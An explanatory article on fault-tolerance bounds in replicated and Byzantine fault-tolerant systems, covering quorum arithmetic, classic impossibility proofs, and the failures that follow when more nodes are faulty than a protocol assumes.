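# Fault-tolerance thresholds in distributed systems and what happens when they are exceeded

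## Replicated systems, faults and the promise to tolerate f of them

A replicated system runs the same service on several computers, so that the service keeps working when some of them break down or start giving wrong answers. Every such system has a limit on how many bad computers it can withstand, its fault-tolerance threshold, and for many designs computer scientists can prove where that limit lies. Most databases built for the cloud depend on replication of this kind, as do blockchains and the newest platforms for training and serving AI models, according to Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*

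Suppose a university building has doors that open when people swipe ID cards, an example adapted from *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007). Four servers each hold the full list of cards and permissions, and all four answer every swipe. One server is faulty and replies "open" to a cancelled card, while the other three reply "refuse". The door's controller follows a rule from *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999). If at most one server can be faulty, the controller acts on a result only when two different servers have sent it. The faulty server cannot supply two matching replies by itself, so the door stays shut. If it sends nothing, the other three still answer, and people with valid cards get in.

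Voting alone is not enough, because the three good servers give the same answer only if they have processed the same requests in the same order. Suppose the security office cancels a card just as its holder swipes it. A server that handles the cancellation first will refuse the card, and a server that handles the swipe first will open the door. Neither server is broken, yet their replies and logs differ. The servers must therefore agree on a sequence of requests before they answer. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the bad server taking part in that agreement, since it can report one order to one server and the opposite order to another.

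Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* that a service on a single server can only be as fault tolerant as the processor that runs it. Greater fault tolerance requires several servers that fail independently. The standard method, state machine replication, treats the service as a deterministic program. Copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order will produce the same outputs, so a working copy can stand in for a faulty one. Replication can also protect against careless or corrupt administrators. If a different administrator runs each door server, one of them cannot open the building alone.

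### Nodes, faults and guarantees

Each of the n machines that run the service is a node, or replica. A node is correct while it follows the protocol and faulty once it departs from it. In a crash fault, the node stops permanently but never sends a false message. In a Byzantine fault, the node may do anything, including sending false messages and colluding with other faulty nodes. A crash is one thing a Byzantine node might do, so a system that withstands f Byzantine faults also withstands f crashes, but the reverse does not hold.

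Byzantine faults come from ordinary hardware as well as from intruders who control servers, although the name suggests malice. Frank and colleagues point to processors at Google and Facebook that occasionally compute wrong results without warning. They put the rate at about 0.01% at Google, compared with an annual failure rate of 4% for ordinary server faults.

The most troublesome Byzantine behaviour is equivocation, in which a faulty node gives different nodes conflicting information. Equivocation need not be intentional. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of a faulty unit that puts a marginal signal on a shared wire, so that some processors read a 0 and others a 1.

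Designers want two guarantees, safety and liveness. Safety, also called consistency, means that no two correct nodes ever accept conflicting results. Liveness means that the system eventually completes every valid request. A door system that never answers anybody is safe but has no liveness, so a claim about one property is worth little without the other. Safety is also narrower than the word implies, because it concerns agreement and not truth. If a card reader misreads a card, all the correct servers will agree on the same wrong card number. Lamport and colleagues state that a solution to their problem guarantees that all processors use the same input value, even when a faulty input device has supplied a meaningless one.

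A quorum is the number of nodes that must agree before the protocol counts a result as decided, which is three in the door system. A quorum of four would let one silent server lock everybody out, and a quorum of two would let the bad server join one good server in deciding "cancellation first" and another good server in deciding "swipe first". The door's controller needs only two matching replies, because at least one of them comes from a correct server, and a correct server replies only after a quorum has settled the order of requests.

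All of this depends on how long messages take. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) distinguishes synchronous, asynchronous and partially synchronous systems. A synchronous system has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor runs than another. An asynchronous system has no such limits. Earlier work that the paper builds on had shown that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one node may crash, because the other nodes cannot tell a crashed node from a slow one.

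Partial synchrony lies between synchrony and asynchrony. Messages may be delayed without limit until some unknown time, called the global stabilization time, after which they arrive within a known delay. This limit only has to hold long enough for the protocol to finish. (In a variant, a fixed limit applies from the start, but nobody knows what it is.) Current work still uses partial synchrony, including *Making Democracy Work* (2025), which presents a protocol for crash faults.

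Practical designs use the model by making only liveness depend on timing. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, argue that relying on a delay limit for safety is dangerous on the internet, because an attacker can usually slow a correct server more easily than take it over. Their system may stop replying during a flood of traffic, but it does not return wrong replies, and it answers when the attack ends.

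### Where the problem came from

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with greatly reduced stability margins. Commercial jets already carried computers, but if one failed the crew could take over its function or do without it. The new aircraft would depend on their computers to fly safely, and engineers usually quoted a required failure probability below one in a billion per hour on a ten-hour flight. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the computer that the research institute SRI designed for these aircraft. Testing cannot confirm such a low failure rate, so the team concluded that they would have to prove the computer's reliability mathematically.

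SIFT ran each task on several off-the-shelf minicomputers and typically took a two-out-of-three vote on the results. The machines had to keep their clocks roughly synchronized to vote on the same step, and three clocks were not enough to guarantee this. In the usual method, each clock reads all three clocks and sets itself to the middle value. Suppose clocks A and B are good but differ slightly, as real clocks do, and C is faulty. C could give A a reading just beyond A's own, on the side away from B, and give B a reading just beyond B's own, on the side away from A. Each good clock's own value is then the middle one, so neither adjusts, and the two drift apart until the system fails. No algorithm for three clocks can rule this out, but the SRI group had one for four clocks that could.

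Although Wensley and colleagues concede that a clock failing in exactly this way can seem "unrealistically malicious", they did not rule it out, because they could exclude only behaviour that they could prove to be sufficiently improbable. Their reasoning is still the best argument for assuming Byzantine faults in a system on which lives depend.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, generalized the difficulty. Each processor holds a private value, such as a clock reading. All nonfaulty processors must end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the entry for each nonfaulty processor must be its true value. With m faulty processors and no signatures on messages, this is possible only if there are at least 3m+1 processors in all. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate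 one fault. He credits colleagues on the SIFT project with formulating the problem, Shostak with the four-processor solution and the impossibility result, and Pease with the solution for any number of faults.

The problem got its name two years later, in a 1982 paper that Lamport said he wrote mainly for that purpose. He had noticed that Dijkstra's "dining philosophers" problem attracted a lot of attention because it was told as a story. In Lamport's story, generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. The generals were originally Albanian, but Lamport made them Byzantine after Jack Goldberg of SRI pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might object.

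The result was slow to reach people who might need it. A former Boeing engineer told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-plane designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that those working on its military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s had not understood it.

### The two standard bounds

Write f for the fault bound, the largest number of faulty nodes for which the guarantee holds. Under partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues proved, agreement despite f crash faults requires

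n ≥ 2f + 1

nodes, and agreement despite f Byzantine faults requires

n ≥ 3f + 1.

In both cases they also gave protocols that work with exactly that many nodes. Tolerating one crash therefore takes three nodes, and tolerating one Byzantine fault takes four. Seven nodes can tolerate three crashes, or two Byzantine faults if they run a protocol designed for those. Extra nodes do not always raise f, since five or six nodes still tolerate only one Byzantine fault. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agreement protocols, still gives the 3f+1 figure, with quorums of 2f+1.

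The thresholds depend as much on the assumptions about the system as on the machines. In a synchronous system with unforgeable signatures on messages, Pease and colleagues showed that correct processors can agree on a common list of values however many others are faulty. Under partial synchrony, the requirement is 3f+1 even with signatures. Schneider's figure of 2f+1 for Byzantine faults applies only to the vote on outputs. It assumes that every correct replica has already received the same requests in the same order, and that step requires the additional nodes.

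### What the guarantee promises

A promise to tolerate f faults is conditional. Schneider defines a system as t fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than t of its components become faulty during some interval of interest. For the door system under partial synchrony, this means that if at most one of the four servers is faulty, no two correct servers accept conflicting results and the system eventually completes every valid request.

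When two servers are faulty, there are f+1 faults and the theorem's condition is false. The system might still work correctly, as Schneider notes, but this is no longer guaranteed. If two door servers crash, the remaining two cannot form a quorum of three, so requests stop completing, but no correct server accepts a wrong result. If an intruder controls two servers, the intruder can open any door on campus.

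The theorem contains no probability either. Four well-kept servers in four cities have the same f of one as four neglected servers on a single shelf. Schneider sees this as an advantage, because a stated number of faults makes the assumption behind correct operation explicit, whereas a mean time between failures does not. He also expected designers to choose the number from statistics on component reliability. SIFT's designers did something equivalent when they designed the system to survive certain likely sequences of failures and separately estimated the probability of anything worse, assuming that hardware faults are uncorrelated. Frank and colleagues complain that today's protocols come with all-or-nothing guarantees, even though the number of faults can always exceed f. The complaint seems fair as a criticism of how people use the theorem, but it does not refute the theorem.

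Judging a claim that a system tolerates f faults requires knowing the bound, what fails when it is exceeded, how anyone would know, and how likely it is that more than f nodes are faulty.

The bound is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of fault and the timing assumption. The interval over which faults are counted also matters, though it is easy to overlook. If replicas are never repaired, faults accumulate, and f has to cover all those that occur during the system's life. Castro and Liskov added a mechanism that periodically restores every replica, so their bound applies only to faults within a window that can be as short as a few minutes.

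Safety and liveness can have different bounds, so designers can partly choose which fails when there are too many faults. In *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye (2025) states that under partial synchrony, a protocol can guarantee safety while an adversary controls less than a fraction α of the nodes, and liveness while it controls less than a fraction β, if and only if α + 2β ≤ 1. Both bounds are usually set to one third, but lowering the liveness bound to one fifth allows a safety bound of up to three fifths.

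According to Li and Mazières, an intruder who controls two of the four door servers in a conventional design can open doors without leaving an audit trail. The intrusion would be hard to detect because the logs would look like those of a normal day.

The probability depends mainly on whether the nodes fail independently. Castro and Liskov warn that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated, because the chance of exceeding the bound is then not much lower than the chance of a single fault, and no voting scheme can mask a software error that affects every replica at once. Four door servers running identical software are exposed to such errors.

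## How to derive the fault bound for a given system

Finding the fault bound for a system requires determining, in order, the kind of fault, the timing assumption, and whether nodes sign their messages. A table then gives the bound, and most of its entries follow from a short calculation.

The Byzantine bound applies if a node might miscalculate or an intruder might take it over, and the crash bound applies only if neither can happen. Dwork and colleagues also studied omission faults, in which a node follows the protocol but some messages it sends or receives are lost. In the table below, omissions have the same bounds as crashes.

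For timing, the network's worst-case delay matters more than its average delay. A system is synchronous only if its designers can name a delay that no message between correct nodes will ever exceed. Choosing an arbitrary limit and treating every late node as faulty does not remove this requirement. As Dwork and colleagues point out, if the limit is too short, all the nodes could soon count as faulty, and the guarantee does not cover faulty nodes. A network that usually delivers messages promptly but has disruptions of unknown length is partially synchronous.

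Signatures matter when one node relays another's message. Without them, a node knows who sent it a message but cannot prove to anyone else what the message said. A node relaying a signed message can withhold it but cannot alter it undetected. Pease and colleagues note that if the only concern is random error, any function that suitably scrambles the data will do as a signature. Protecting against an intruder requires cryptographically strong signatures and keys that the intruder cannot steal.

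Dwork and colleagues tabulated the smallest number of nodes with which a deterministic protocol can reach agreement despite f faults. They proved the entries for partial synchrony themselves and took the unsigned Byzantine entry for synchrony from Pease and colleagues. For the asynchronous column, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one node might crash.

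| Kind of fault | Synchrony | Partial synchrony | Asynchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, with or without signatures | any number of nodes | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any number of nodes | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

"Any number of nodes" means that the protocol works however many nodes are faulty. For Byzantine faults with signed messages, this holds for broadcasting a value, but not for every task.

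### Counting the overlap between quorums

The entries for partial synchrony come from counting how many nodes two quorums have in common. Suppose a protocol treats a result as decided once q of the n nodes have voted for it. As many as f nodes may never reply, and the others cannot wait for them forever, so

q ≤ n − f.

The quorum must not be too small either. Two quorums contain 2q votes between them but draw on only n nodes, so at least 2q − n nodes have voted in both. If all of those nodes are faulty, they can vote for one result in one quorum and for a conflicting result in the other, and the system will decide both. At least one node in the overlap must therefore be correct, because a correct node never votes for two conflicting results. That requires

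2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Putting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into this inequality gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1.

For the four door servers, with f = 1, the quorum must be at most three and at least three. Any two groups of three servers share at least two. Only one of these can be faulty, and the other will not vote for both "cancellation first" and "swipe first". With three servers, the quorum could be no larger than two, and two pairs may share only one server, which could be the faulty one.

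Castro and Liskov derive the same bound slightly differently. A node must be able to proceed after receiving replies from n − f others. The f nodes that have not replied may be correct but slow, in which case f of the replies received may come from faulty nodes. Replies from correct nodes must outnumber those from faulty nodes, so n − 2f > f.

The smallest safe Byzantine quorum is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. The commonly quoted 2f + 1 is safe only when n is exactly 3f + 1. With f = 1, adding a fifth server to a four-server system and leaving the quorum at three makes the system less safe, because two quorums might then overlap in just one server, which could be the faulty one. Five servers need a quorum of four. Frank and colleagues use quorums of the smallest safe size in their calculations for Castro and Liskov's protocol: four of five, five of seven and six of eight.

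A node that can only crash never votes for conflicting results, so the overlap between quorums can be smaller. One shared node is enough, and the condition becomes 2q − n ≥ 1. Substituting q = n − f gives n ≥ 2f + 1. Three nodes can tolerate one crash with quorums of two, and in general a simple majority is a large enough quorum.

More generally, if the overlap must contain at least k nodes, the system needs n ≥ 2f + k. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) applies this kind of reasoning to data that clients write to one quorum and read from another. Suppose the security office writes a new, unsigned permission to three of four servers, and a door later reads from three. The two sets may share only two servers. If one of them is faulty, a single correct server reports the new permission, and the door cannot distinguish that report from a false one. The overlap must contain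 f + 1 correct servers besides the f faulty ones, so k is 2f + 1 and the system needs n ≥ 4f + 1. Here, five servers with quorums of four would be enough. If the office signs the permission, a faulty server cannot alter it undetected, so one correct server in the overlap is enough and the system needs only n ≥ 3f + 1.

Malkhi and Reiter also replaced the number f with a list of the sets of servers that might fail together. For unsigned data, a suitable quorum system exists if and only if no four sets on the list together cover all the servers. For example, in a system of six servers, two might share a rack and fail as a pair, while each of the other four might fail only alone. Four sets can then cover at most five servers, so six servers are enough if the list is correct, whereas setting f to two to allow for the shared rack would require nine.

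Real protocols use more than one kind of quorum because they have to replace a leader that fails. In most of them, a leader proposes the order of requests, one quorum stores each decision, and another approves a new leader. Frank and colleagues state the conditions for these quorums separately. In Raft, a widely used protocol for crash faults, the sizes of the storing quorum and the electing quorum must add up to more than n, so that every stored decision reaches a new leader. The sizes of two electing quorums must also add up to more than n, so that two leaders cannot be elected at once. A five-node system could store decisions on only two nodes if it required four votes to elect a leader, but then it could not replace a leader after two crashes. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the number of Byzantine nodes must be smaller than the overlap between a storing quorum and an electing quorum,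 and smaller than the overlap between any two quorums that check that a leader has not proposed conflicting requests.

### Why three generals are not enough

Counting quorums shows how many nodes a voting protocol needs. Lamport and colleagues explain why no other design can work with fewer when messages are unsigned, even under synchrony. In their example, a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to two lieutenants, who can then tell each other what they received. One of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must take the same action, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

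Suppose Lieutenant 1 is loyal and receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is a traitor who sent different orders and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases and so must act the same way in both. Lieutenant 1 has to attack if the commander is loyal, and must therefore attack whenever the commander says so, whatever Lieutenant 2 reports.

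The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2. If a loyal Lieutenant 2 receives "retreat" from the commander, he must retreat even if Lieutenant 1 reports "attack", because Lieutenant 1 might be lying. A treacherous commander can exploit this by sending "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other. Both lieutenants are loyal, so each must obey the order he received, and one attacks while the other retreats.

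Lamport and colleagues then advise readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The argument's weakness is its assumption that a liar can answer any number of further questions consistently. Pease and colleagues had already given a formal proof that allows for unlimited rounds of messages. *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f*, a 2019 post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains a later proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt that is easier to picture.

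Suppose a protocol for three nodes, A, B and C, tolerates one Byzantine fault. We can run two copies of each node's program, connected in a ring: A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. The first three copies start with the value 1 and the primed copies with 0. Each copy has one neighbour of each of the other two types, as its program expects, so it cannot detect the ring.

To the neighbours A and B, the rest of the ring is indistinguishable from a single faulty C running the other four programs. A and B both started with 1, so they must decide 1. By the same argument, B′ and C′ must decide 0. But C′ and A are also neighbours, and to them the rest of the ring could be a single faulty B, so they must agree. This contradicts their earlier decisions, 0 for C′ and 1 for A, so no such protocol can exist. The proof also shows that a faulty node can keep its lies consistent by simulating the other nodes.

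Lamport and colleagues extend the three-node result to larger systems, also by simulation. Suppose a protocol allowed six nodes to tolerate two Byzantine faults. Three computers could then run two nodes each. If one computer were faulty, at most two nodes would be faulty, so the protocol would still work. The three computers would then tolerate one fault, which the three-node result rules out. The same construction shows that n nodes cannot tolerate f Byzantine faults when n is at least three and no more than 3f.

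Requiring only approximate agreement does not help. Lamport and colleagues consider lieutenants who need only attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he gives. If three generals could manage that, the commander could encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock. A lieutenant who settled on a time near either hour would obey the corresponding order. One who settled on a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. This would solve the original problem, so approximate agreement must also be impossible for three generals. The result matters for clocks because they only need to agree approximately.

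Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it was, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same decision. Tolerating more faults takes more nodes and more rounds of relaying, and the protocol of Pease and colleagues uses f + 1 rounds for f faults.

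### What signatures and timing change

Signatures prevent the simulation because a faulty node cannot forge the other nodes' signatures. If the treacherous commander in the three-generals example signs both orders, each lieutenant forwards the signed order he received to the other. Both then see that the commander signed conflicting orders, so they know he is the traitor and can apply a rule they fixed beforehand, such as retreating. A treacherous lieutenant can withhold an order but cannot invent one. Decentralized Thoughts adds that proof of work, the computational puzzle behind Bitcoin, can have a similar effect without a prior exchange of keys, because an attacker with limited computing power cannot simulate enough other participants. Protocols of this type can tolerate more than a third of the participants being corrupt.

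The lieutenants' remedy fails if the forwarded orders arrive late, so signatures do not reduce the bound under partial synchrony. To prove this, Dwork and colleagues divide a system of at most 3f nodes into groups P, Q and R, each with no more than f members. If R has crashed and all nodes started with 0, P and Q must decide 0 without waiting for R. If P has crashed and all nodes started with 1, Q and R must decide 1 without waiting for P.

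Suppose instead that P starts with 0, R starts with 1 and Q is Byzantine. The members of Q behave towards P as if they had started with 0 and R were dead, and towards R as if they had started with 1 and P were dead. The network delays all messages between P and R until both groups have decided, so P decides 0 and R decides 1. Q doesn't need to forge anything, since it signs both sets of messages with its own keys. P and R can use the signatures to expose Q once they compare messages, but by then they have already made conflicting decisions.

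Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) stresses that the attack works only if Q lies and messages between P and R are delayed for a long time. If either condition is ruled out, a system can tolerate more faults. If nodes can only crash, the proof needs two groups, each of which assumes the other has crashed, and the bound is 2f + 1. If messages always arrive on time, one correct node can warn all the others, so synchronous protocols typically wait for f + 1 nodes out of 2f + 1, while partially synchronous ones wait for 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1.

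The bound depends on the kind of delay as well. Dwork and colleagues also considered systems in which messages arrive within a known time but processor speeds are uncertain. For signed Byzantine faults, the bound in these systems is 2f + 1, which is between the values for full and partial synchrony.

Fischer and colleagues proved the asynchronous result by constructing, for any deterministic protocol meant to survive one crash, a run in which it never decides. They called a state bivalent if both decisions were still possible. Some starting state must be bivalent. If none were, there would be two starting states that differed in only one node's input but led to opposite decisions. If that node stayed silent from the start, the others could not tell the two states apart and would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any bivalent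 state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system in another bivalent state. If the network repeats this forever, it delivers every message and the nodes never decide.

No node crashes in that run, but the possibility of a crash is enough because the others must be ready to continue without any node that is silent. When the fault occurs also matters. Fischer and colleagues show that a bare majority of live nodes can always agree if the faulty nodes are dead before the protocol starts and none dies later. They also suggest getting around their result by assuming something about timing or by accepting a protocol that finishes only with probability 1.

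### Broadcast, agreement and replication

Published bounds sometimes appear to conflict because they concern different tasks. In a broadcast, one designated node sends a value, and all correct nodes must accept the same value. In agreement, every node starts with its own value, and if all correct nodes start with the same value, they must decide on it. State machine replication repeats agreement for each request, and clients must also be able to trust the replies.

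Broadcast and agreement differ most clearly for Byzantine faults under synchrony with signatures, where broadcast works with any number of faulty nodes but agreement requires at least 2f + 1 nodes. Suppose half the nodes start with 0, half start with 1, and all of them follow the protocol. If the nodes with 1 are faulty, the others must decide 0, and if the nodes with 0 are faulty, the others must decide 1. The messages are the same in both cases as when every node is correct, so correct nodes would disagree in that third case. This probably explains why a later note by Lamport on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as the requirement with signatures, although the paper has a signed protocol for any number of faults. The protocol gives all correct nodes the same list of values, but a majority vote on that list is reliable only if most of the nodes are correct.

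Replication needs 2f + 1 nodes under the same assumptions, because a client waits for f + 1 matching replies and may get none from the f faulty nodes. If nodes can only crash, every reply is correct, so f + 1 nodes are enough under synchrony.

Under partial synchrony, all three tasks need 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine faults. The distinction between them matters again under asynchrony, where deterministic agreement is impossible. Reliable broadcast, a weaker task, is still possible with 3f + 1 nodes because it allows correct nodes to wait forever if the sender is faulty. A vendor who quotes a bound for "Byzantine broadcast" may therefore be describing something much weaker than a replicated database.

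### What a wrong assumption costs

Companies run a lot of infrastructure on protocols that assume nodes fail only by crashing. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the databases and configuration stores etcd, CockroachDB and Consul among the systems that use Raft or similar protocols. It shows how a single Byzantine node can break the safety of any of these protocols.

Five nodes with quorums of three can tolerate two crashes, but a corrupt leader can send one entry to two of the followers and a conflicting entry for the same log position to the other two. Each pair forms a quorum of three with the leader, so both entries count as decided. A corrupt follower can do similar damage during an election. Suppose it has helped two nodes decide an entry that the other two have not yet received. If one of those other two stands for leader, the corrupt follower can vote for it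 as if it had never received the entry, and the new leader can then have a different entry decided in the same position.

Adding nodes does not make a Raft cluster tolerate Byzantine faults. In a cluster of 101 nodes, two majorities of 51 may share only one node. The cluster can survive 50 crashes, but if that shared node sends conflicting messages, the two majorities can make conflicting decisions. Such faults can also occur without an attacker. A Cloudflare outage in 2020 began when a network switch partly failed and disrupted a Raft-based cluster.

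Wrongly assuming synchrony is just as dangerous. In *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, Blum, Katz and Loss (2019) warn that synchronous protocols are generally insecure if the network exceeds the time limit. For example, in the signed protocol for three generals, a traitorous commander can order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. If the orders the lieutenants forward to each other arrive after the deadline, each has seen only one signed order and obeys it, so they act differently even though only one of the three generals is a traitor.

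Castro and Liskov describe a way to exploit this in two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which removed unresponsive nodes from the group. An attacker could slow correct nodes down until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. Suppose a group of seven nodes can tolerate two Byzantine faults and the attacker controls two nodes. Once three correct nodes have been expelled, the attacker controls two of the remaining four without having broken into another machine, and a group of four can tolerate only one fault.

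Cautious assumptions about faults or timing also have drawbacks. Under partial synchrony, tolerating f Byzantine faults takes f more nodes than tolerating f crashes. Blum and colleagues note that protocols for asynchronous networks remain secure when messages arrive promptly, but tolerate a smaller fraction of faults than a synchronous design could.

### Removing the adversary's control over delivery

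Changing one assumption can move the bound substantially. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) keeps Byzantine nodes and unlimited delays but removes the adversary's power to choose the order in which messages arrive. At each step, the network picks a sender and a receiver at random and delivers the oldest message waiting between them. An earlier version picked individual messages at random, which let faulty nodes influence the order by flooding the network.

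The proof by Dwork and colleagues depends on preventing P and R from communicating until both have decided. With random delivery, the chance of preventing communication between any two correct nodes shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Danezis and colleagues use this in a protocol for 2f + 1 nodes that resembles the signed relaying of the three generals. In each of its f + 1 phases, nodes repeat their messages for R rounds, which together serve as one synchronous round.

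They show that the probability of any correct node failing to hear from another during a phase is at most

n(n − 1)e^(−RC(n − f)),

where C is the smallest probability with which the network picks any given pair that has a message waiting. With three nodes, one of them faulty, and an even choice among the nine possible pairs, 100 rounds per phase bring the total for the two phases to about three in a billion.

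The guarantees depend on the number of nodes:

| Nodes | Agreement between correct nodes | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| 3f + 1 | always | with probability 1 |
| 2f + 1 | with high probability | always |
| f + 2 | with high probability | always |

With f + 2 nodes, a further concession is that the nodes have to keep a unanimous starting value only if every node is correct, so one faulty node is allowed to change the result. Danezis and colleagues also prove that, even with random delivery, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement and termination in every run if one node may crash.

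Randomness inside the nodes would not have the same effect. Protocols in which nodes toss coins can avoid the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues, but they still need at least 3f + 1 nodes because an adversary who controls delivery can delay messages between two groups of correct nodes.

Whether a designer can rely on the lower numbers depends on who controls the network. Danezis and colleagues present the model as a useful abstraction, not as a more accurate description of real networks. They were prompted by asynchronous protocols that had kept making progress for long periods on ordinary wide-area networks without the coin tosses that theory requires. That is good evidence that ordinary networks do not behave like a malicious scheduler, but it concerns only liveness in the absence of an attack. If an attacker can slow chosen links for long enough, a system with 2f + 1 nodes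 can split in the way Dwork and colleagues described.

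## What fails past the bound, and how to choose it

With f + 1 faulty nodes, a system may accept conflicting results, accept invented ones, or stop. Designers have considerable control over which happens, mostly through quorum size.

### Two liars among four servers

The four door servers from the earlier example are running Castro and Liskov's protocol with quorums of three. Servers 1 and 2 are correct. An intruder controls servers 3 and 4, one more than the protocol allows, and can also slow the link between servers 1 and 2. Server 3 is the leader, so it assigns each request a numbered position in the log. The servers vote twice on every proposal, first to confirm that they have seen the same one and then to commit it.

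The security office cancels a card just as its holder swipes it. Server 3 tells server 1 that the cancellation has position 8 in the log, and tells server 2 that the swipe has position 8. Servers 3 and 4 then vote for both proposals, sending server 1 only their votes for the cancellation and server 2 only their votes for the swipe. In each round, server 1 collects three votes for the cancellation, its own and those from servers 3 and 4, so it commits the cancellation. Server 2 likewise collects three votes for the swipe and commits that. Each correct server now has a valid certificate, a set of matching votes from a quorum, and can't detect the conflict until a message from the other arrives. The two quorums overlap only in servers 3 and 4, so no correct server was asked for a second vote that it could refuse.

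*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that uses a change of leader. Servers 1, 3 and 4 commit the cancellation, but server 2 receives no messages about it. The leader then times out. Its successor asks the servers what they last voted to commit and waits for three answers. Servers 3 and 4 conceal their votes for the cancellation, server 2 truthfully reports that it cast none, and server 1's answer is late. The new leader therefore proposes the swipe for the same position, and servers 2, 3 and 4 commit it. This can happen even if the new leader is server 2 and follows the protocol correctly throughout. This version is harder to trace because no server votes for two proposals under the same leader.

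An intruder who only wants a door controller to accept a false result has an easier option, because the controller acts on two matching replies and servers 3 and 4 can supply both without touching the other two servers' logs. Li and Mazières add that such an attacker can invent past requests, undo operations that clients have already seen completed, and return results that no valid sequence of requests could have produced.

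With two faulty servers, these failures are possible but not certain. The logs split only if the faulty servers coordinate their votes while messages between the correct servers are late. Two servers with unrelated hardware faults would probably return different wrong answers, and the controller would still find a matching pair among the correct replies. If both faulty servers stop responding, the system merely halts.

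### When the extra faults are silent

Wang, Kullberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Bracha to Coded MBRB*, tested three reliable broadcast protocols with silent nodes. In one test, they ran Bracha's protocol, the oldest of the three, on 30 nodes. When nine nodes were silent, all 21 others accepted the sender's value, but when ten were silent, none of the others accepted anything.

The set-up partly caused this sudden drop. As the team increased the number of silent nodes, it also raised the number of faults the protocol assumed, which made the quorums larger. By Bracha's usual rules, a system set for ten faults needs 21 matching messages, but only 20 nodes were still sending messages. A system set for nine faults would have needed 20, so it could probably have kept working with ten silent nodes.

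Wang and colleagues also tested a sender that gave one value to half the nodes and a different value to the other half. No node accepted either value, because neither half was large enough for a quorum. Their checker found no conflicting results in 92,190 runs, which is good evidence about how the system handles silent nodes. It is weak evidence about collusion, because no run had enough colluding faulty nodes to fill the overlap between two quorums.

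Oglio and Nesterenko (2026), in *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator*, simulated larger groups of Byzantine nodes. They ran Castro and Liskov's protocol on 19 nodes, enough to tolerate six Byzantine faults. Each Byzantine node sent the normal value to half of its recipients and a conflicting value to the rest. The number of values committed per run fell gradually, from 166 with no Byzantine nodes to 134 with six. Once the number of Byzantine nodes passed seven, throughput rose sharply and delays shortened, because those nodes had defeated the protocol. An operator who monitored only speed would have mistaken this for an improvement.

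Crash-tolerant protocols fail less severely, provided the extra faults are crashes. In the conditions Frank and colleagues give for Raft, liveness depends on the number of crashed nodes but safety does not. If three of five nodes crash, the other two cannot elect a leader or decide anything new. Earlier decisions still stand, and work can resume when one of the three comes back.

Oglio and Nesterenko's simulation of Raft shows the same pattern. With 21 nodes, throughput declined smoothly up to eight crashes and was zero at ten. A majority of 21 is 11, so the cluster should have survived ten crashes. Perhaps the simulated leader waited for 11 replies without counting itself.

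Agreement survives crashes only if nodes keep what they have stored. Suppose nodes A and B of a three-node Raft cluster have stored a decision that C has not yet received. B restarts with a damaged disk that has lost the decision, and A then goes offline. B and C form a majority with no record of the decision, so they can replace it with a different one. B's fault is no longer a plain crash, because B now behaves as if it had never accepted the decision. In *Protocol-Aware Recovery for Consensus-Based Storage*, Alagappan, Ganesan and colleagues showed experimentally that LogCabin and ZooKeeper could lose data or become unavailable after storage faults. Their modified versions recovered safely and ran almost as fast as the originals.

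### Choosing the quorum size

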